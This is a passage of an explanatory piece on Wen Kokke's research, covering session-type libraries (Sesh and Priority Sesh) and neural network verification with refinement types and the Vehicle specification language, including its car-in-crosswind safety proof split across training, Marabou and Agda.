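The library's guarantees come from Exceptional GV, a version of GV by Simon Fowler and colleagues that allows for failure. Kokke claimed that Sesh preserves most of them, but she had tested this rather than proved it. In her view, the tools for proving Rust code correct weren't mature enough in 2019. The tests caught several errors. Exceptional GV doesn't cover Sesh's operation for waiting for the first of several messages.

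### Two interfaces in Haskell

Kokke and Dardha released Priority Sesh in 2021 for Linear Haskell, an extension of Haskell that can require a function to use its argument exactly once. Forgetting an endpoint is therefore a type error, not just a warning. Programs can still cancel a session explicitly, and a process waiting for a message then gets a runtime error.

The library has a simple interface and a more flexible one. The simple interface hides `new` and offers `connect`, which creates a channel and immediately passes one end to a new process. The connections between processes then always form a tree or several separate trees, so programmers can't write `woops`, but they can't write `totallyFine` either.

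The flexible interface uses priorities, which the programmer must write into the types. Kokke and Dardha demonstrate it with a scheduler that passes a number through three processes that each add one. The scheduler receives the number at priority 0, sends it to the first process at 1, gets it back at 2, and so on until it returns the result at 7. If the programmer swapped two of these steps without changing their priorities, the compiler would reject the program. This scheduler has tree-shaped connections, but the three processes could also pass the number directly to one another in a ring. No earlier Haskell library could guarantee that programs with such rings would not deadlock.

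The main limitation of the flexible interface is that it doesn't support recursion. For example, a server might add up numbers until the client asks for the total. Every round has to happen later than the one before, so if one round starts at priority o, the following steps need o + 1, o + 2 and so on. The Haskell compiler GHC couldn't verify that o is less than o + 1 when o was unknown, so it rejected the server. The simple interface accepts it. Programmers therefore had to choose between circular connections and protocols of unlimited length, which many real servers need.

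Kokke and Dardha also proved that every well-typed program in their variant of Priority GV translates into a well-typed program that uses the library. The library can therefore express everything in that language, but the proof doesn't rule out deadlocks in every Haskell program that compiles. Haskell also doesn't check that functions terminate, so a process that loops forever can leave another waiting.

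## Verifying neural networks and the Vehicle language

A neural network is a function with thousands or millions of numbers that a training program adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. People usually can't tell from the numbers what the network will do, so they can't check it line by line as they would an ordinary program. Kokke began publishing on this problem in 2020, the same year she published papers on PLFA and on races in linear logic.

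Kokke and her co-authors started with adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make a network give the wrong answer. For example, a network might recognise a photo of a shoe but call it a bag after someone changes a few pixels. In *Continuous Verification of Machine Learning*, Komendantskaya, Kokke and Kienitz (2020) wrote that no existing neural network was robust against such attacks.

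### Robustness as a type

If f is the network and x̂ is a particular input, such as the photo of the shoe, we can define robustness around x̂ like this:

```
for every x:   ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ε   ⇒   ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ
```

In words, every input within distance ε of x̂ must give an output within δ of the output for x̂. Testing can't establish this because there are too many such inputs to try.

A refinement type is an ordinary type narrowed by a logical condition, such as "numbers greater than zero". The formula has one condition on the input and one on the output, so a robust network is a function from one refinement type to another. *Neural networks, secure by construction* (Kokke, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2020) presented two libraries based on this idea, StarChild for the language F* and Lazuli for Liquid Haskell. Both languages pass the conditions to an SMT solver, a program that checks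 whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. If no input breaks the condition, the network passes the type checker.

The example in the documentation for *StarChild* is a single neuron that computes "and". It adds its two inputs and, in effect, checks whether the sum is above about 1.4801. An input counts as true if it is within ε = 0.24 of 1, and as false if it is within ε of 0. Two true inputs add up to at least 0.76 + 0.76 = 1.52, while a true and a false one add up to at most 1.24 + 0.24 = 1.48. F* can therefore prove that the neuron is robust for this ε, which is almost the largest value that works.

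StarChild came with two networks trained on pictures of clothing, and F* could not type-check the larger one. Judging by its file name, one of the two has 100 inputs, 64 hidden nodes and 10 outputs, or about 7,000 parameters. The paper concluded that SMT solvers don't scale to the sizes needed for network verification. Komendantskaya, Kokke and Kienitz calculated that even a simple network for reading handwritten digits has 101,770 parameters, which they expected to be too large for any SMT solver.

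They also pointed out that networks have an advantage over ordinary programs. Many different networks can do the same job, so if one fails verification, we can train another for the desired property and verify again. They called this cycle continuous verification and argued that it needed programming language support. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), which Kokke did not co-write, later made a similar case for the whole field.

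### Several properties with one name

In 2022, Kokke was one of seven authors of a case study on robustness led by Marco Casadio. Researchers had been using the word for several different properties, and Daggitt and colleagues list four of them in their 2022 paper on Vehicle:

- Standard robustness is the formula above.
- Lipschitz robustness limits the change in the output to a fixed multiple of the change in the input.
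- Classification robustness requires the network to keep choosing the same class.
- Approximate classification robustness requires the score for the right class to stay above some threshold.

Training a network for one of these properties does not guarantee another. Suppose a network scores a photo 0.51 for "cat" and 0.49 for "dog", and a small change to the photo swaps the two scores. The answer has changed, but the output has moved so little that the network can still satisfy standard robustness with δ = 0.05. If the scores instead go from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.60 and 0.40, the answer is still "cat", but the output has moved by much more than δ.

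Komendantskaya and Aspinall, who led a related project, concluded that building even such simple knowledge into training is "fraught with difficult choices and pitfalls". It therefore helps to have a language that lets people state exactly which property they want.

### A car in a crosswind

Robustness is a property of a network alone, but a network is often one part of a larger system. Vehicle is for proving things about the whole system. Its main example, adapted from a 1990 paper by Boyer, Green and Moore, is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide. The car must stay within 3 metres of the centre while a crosswind pushes it sideways. At each time step, the wind speed changes by at most 1, and the car's position sensor is off by at most 0.25. A neural network receives the current and previous sensor readings and outputs a change in the car's sideways velocity.

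The team modelled the car in Agda. In each step, the car moves by its velocity plus the wind speed. If neither changes, it repeats its last move, so its next position is:

```
next  =  now + (now − before) + y + shift
```

Here `y` is the network's output and `shift` is the change in the wind. If the car was at 1 and is now at 2, it is heading for 3. An output of −3 would bring it back to the centre, apart from any change in the wind. In general, the ideal output is −(2 × now − before). The network only has the sensor readings, so the specification requires its output to be within 1.25 of the ideal for those readings:

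```
−1.25  <  y + 2 × current − previous  <  1.25
```

The network has to satisfy this whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25, a range that covers every position on the road plus the sensor error.

We can now see why this keeps the car on the road. Its next position can differ from the centre for four reasons:

- The network's output is off by less than 1.25.
- The error in the current reading counts twice, which adds up to 0.5.
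- The error in the previous reading adds up to 0.25.
- The wind adds up to 1.

These limits add up to exactly 3, so the car stays less than 3 metres from the centre. The same argument applies at the next step, and Agda checks a proof by induction that covers any number of steps. The proof holds for any controller that satisfies the specification, whether or not it is a neural network.

The theorem depends on the model's assumptions, so it no longer applies if a gust changes the wind speed by 1.5 in one step. Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy because a real car has more complicated dynamics and must also avoid obstacles and reach a destination.

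### The embedding gap

The remaining step is to prove that a particular network satisfies the specification. Networks usually train best on inputs in a small standard range, so the program around the car's network uses the formula (x + 4) / 8 to rescale each reading from between −4 and 4 metres to between 0 and 1. A reading of 3.25 metres becomes 0.90625, and one of −3.25 metres becomes 0.09375.

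The specification is in metres, but a tool that verifies the network needs a condition on the rescaled numbers. The distance between the two is the embedding gap. Daggitt and colleagues split the full proof into three parts, where s is the surrounding program, e rescales the inputs, f is the network, and u converts its outputs back:

```
1.  for every h:   Φ(h)  ⇒  Ψ(s(h))
2.  for every g:   Ξ(g)  ⇒  Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e)
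3.  Ξ(f)
```

For the car, Ψ is the property that it stays on the road, Φ is the specification in metres, and Ξ is the same specification for the rescaled numbers. People can prove part 1 in a proof assistant, and a neural network verifier can prove part 3.

Neither tool suits Part 2, which bridges the gap. Verifiers aren't designed to reason about arbitrary code that converts inputs and outputs. In a proof assistant, someone would have to write out Ξ and reason about it by hand, and for images Ξ can involve tens of thousands of inputs. People usually wrote the property separately for training, verification and the proof assistant, then judged informally that the three versions meant the same thing. A mistake in the rescaling could then lead to a correct proof of the wrong property.

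### One specification, three translations

With Vehicle, people write the property once, in real-world units. The car's specification looks roughly like this:

```
@network
controller : Tensor Rat [2] -> Tensor Rat [1]

normalise x = foreach i . (x ! i + 4) / 8

safeInput x  = -3.25 <= x ! current <= 3.25 and
               -3.25 <= x ! previous <= 3.25

safeOutput x =
  let y = controller (normalise x) ! velocity in
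  -1.25 < y + 2 * (x ! current) - (x ! previous) < 1.25

@property
safe = forall x . safeInput x => safeOutput x
```

The `!` operator picks out one number from a list. The dependent types record how many numbers the network takes and returns, so Vehicle rejects a specification that refers to a third input. The network is stored in a separate file in ONNX, a standard format. Vehicle's compiler translates the specification into three forms.

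The first is for training. Vehicle turns the property into a loss function, which measures how far the network is from satisfying it. In one of the methods described in *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems* (Daggitt, 2026), 0 means true and 1 means false. If two statements have the values a and b, "a or b" becomes a × b, which is 0 if either is true. "a and b" becomes a + b − a × b, which is 0 only if both are. For example, if the values are 0.5 and 0.2, "and" gives 0.6 and "or" gives 0.1. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss. This makes the property more likely to hold but doesn't guarantee it, so the network still needs verification.

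The second translation is for Marabou, a neural network verifier based on SMT solving. Kokke is also one of the authors of the paper on Marabou 2.0, according to the references in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024), which she wrote with Daggitt and Atkey. Vehicle asks Marabou to look for a counterexample. If x0 is the current reading after rescaling, the reading in metres is 8 × x0 − 4, and the same goes for x1 and the previous reading. Vehicle substitutes these into the specification and gets two queries. With the terms rearranged, one of them is:

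```
0.09375 ≤ x0 ≤ 0.90625
0.09375 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.90625
16 x0 − 8 x1 + y0 ≥ 5.25
```

This query looks for an output that is too high. The other query has `≤ 2.75` in the last line and looks for an output that is too low. If neither query has a solution, the network satisfies the specification. If Marabou finds a solution, Vehicle converts it back to metres so that the user can see which readings caused the failure. The 2022 version of Vehicle couldn't undo even a simple rescaling like this, and its car example avoided the problem by giving readings to the network in metres.

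The 2022 network had over 20,000 nodes, and Marabou answered both queries in about 20 seconds on a laptop. Earlier proofs in Coq had involved networks of 10 or 20 nodes. But Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that the task is easy. A single neuron that multiplies the current reading by −2 and adds the previous one would solve it perfectly. The result shows that Vehicle can connect a fairly large network to a proof assistant, but not that Marabou could verify a network of that size on a hard problem. According to the 2025 paper, other verifiers can prove some properties of networks with millions of neurons.

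Vehicle also treats a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them, often to 32 bits or fewer. An output just under 1.25 in exact arithmetic could be slightly above it in practice. Researchers have found that rounding affects the verifiers too, and how to deal with it is an open problem.

The third translation is for the proof assistant Agda. Vehicle generates a file that declares the controller as an unknown function and states that this function satisfies the specification. The proof about the car imports this file. Marabou proves a numerical property of the network, without reference to roads or wind, and Agda proves that a controller with this property keeps the car on the road.

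People who write proofs in Agda may recheck their files several times a minute, so running Marabou each time would be too slow. Vehicle instead saves the result along with a hash, a short fingerprint of the network file. If someone retrains the network, the fingerprint no longer matches and Agda rejects the proof. In 2022, Vehicle still could not detect when someone edited the statement in the generated Agda file.

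Agda doesn't check Marabou's reasoning, so the final theorem depends on both Marabou and Vehicle being correct. The team proved in Agda that the translations for training and verification are correct, but they have not done the same for the translation to Agda. Users can rely less on the verifier if it produces a certificate that another program can check. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues developed such a checker in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, but in 2025 Vehicle's developers were still exploring how to use certificates.

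Vehicle now also works with Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026), Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues proved the car theorem in all four systems and used Rocq to prove the safety of a medical device whose state changes continuously. Kokke is not an author. The Isabelle/HOL and Imandra versions don't yet use the saved results, so they lack Agda's automatic check that the network file is unchanged.

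### Explaining why a specification fails

Vehicle can express properties that Marabou can't verify. Marabou needs linear constraints, which can add variables and multiply them by constants but can't multiply two variables together. It also can't handle a property that mixes "for every" with "there exists", such as "for every wind speed there is a safe steering angle".

Some specifications are over 300 lines long, so the cause of a failure can be hard to find. For example, a function near the top might multiply its two arguments, and a line near the bottom might call it with two of the network's inputs. Only the combination is a problem, since the function would be fine if one argument were a constant.

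Kokke and four colleagues published a solution in 2023. When a specification fails, the compiler replaces all of its types with unknowns and runs the type checker again under different rules, by which a constant times a linear expression is linear and the product of two expressions that contain variables is non-linear. By propositions as types, the type checker's result is also a proof that the specification is non-linear, and the compiler uses this proof to explain to the user where the problem comes from. This is an unusual use of dependent types, which Vehicle relies on more in its compiler than in the specifications people write.

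### Kokke's part in Vehicle

According to the 2025 paper's contribution statement, Daggitt, Kokke, Atkey and Komendantskaya developed the ideas and the analysis, with help from Luca Arnaboldi. Daggitt and Kokke built Vehicle, with help from Atkey and Natalia Slusarz. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and Atkey wrote the paper.

In 2022, Daggitt and Komendantskaya worked on Vehicle at Heriot-Watt, and Kokke and Atkey worked on it at Strathclyde. Kokke remained involved after she moved to Well-Typed, her affiliation on the 2025 paper. That paper accompanied an invited talk at FSCD, a conference on formal methods of computation and deduction. In the June 2026 talk, Daggitt named her as a contributor and reported 22 contributors from seven universities, with uses including a drone controller and a drug-delivery system.

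Her public positions on AI are mostly about verification. The 2020 papers argue that people should build safety properties into networks during training and need better programming languages to do it. The 2025 paper adds that Vehicle suits only tasks with a clear definition of correct behaviour, so it is hard to apply to language or images.

She has also addressed a social question about AI. In September 2022, she and Lilith W. Lee gave a talk, "How to Talk about Youtube Radicalisation", at the Extreme Beliefs conference in Amsterdam. Its subtitle refers to "Recommender-Driven Radicalisation", the idea that video recommendation systems may lead viewers towards extreme beliefs. Kokke lists the talk without an abstract, so the title is the only public evidence of what they argued.
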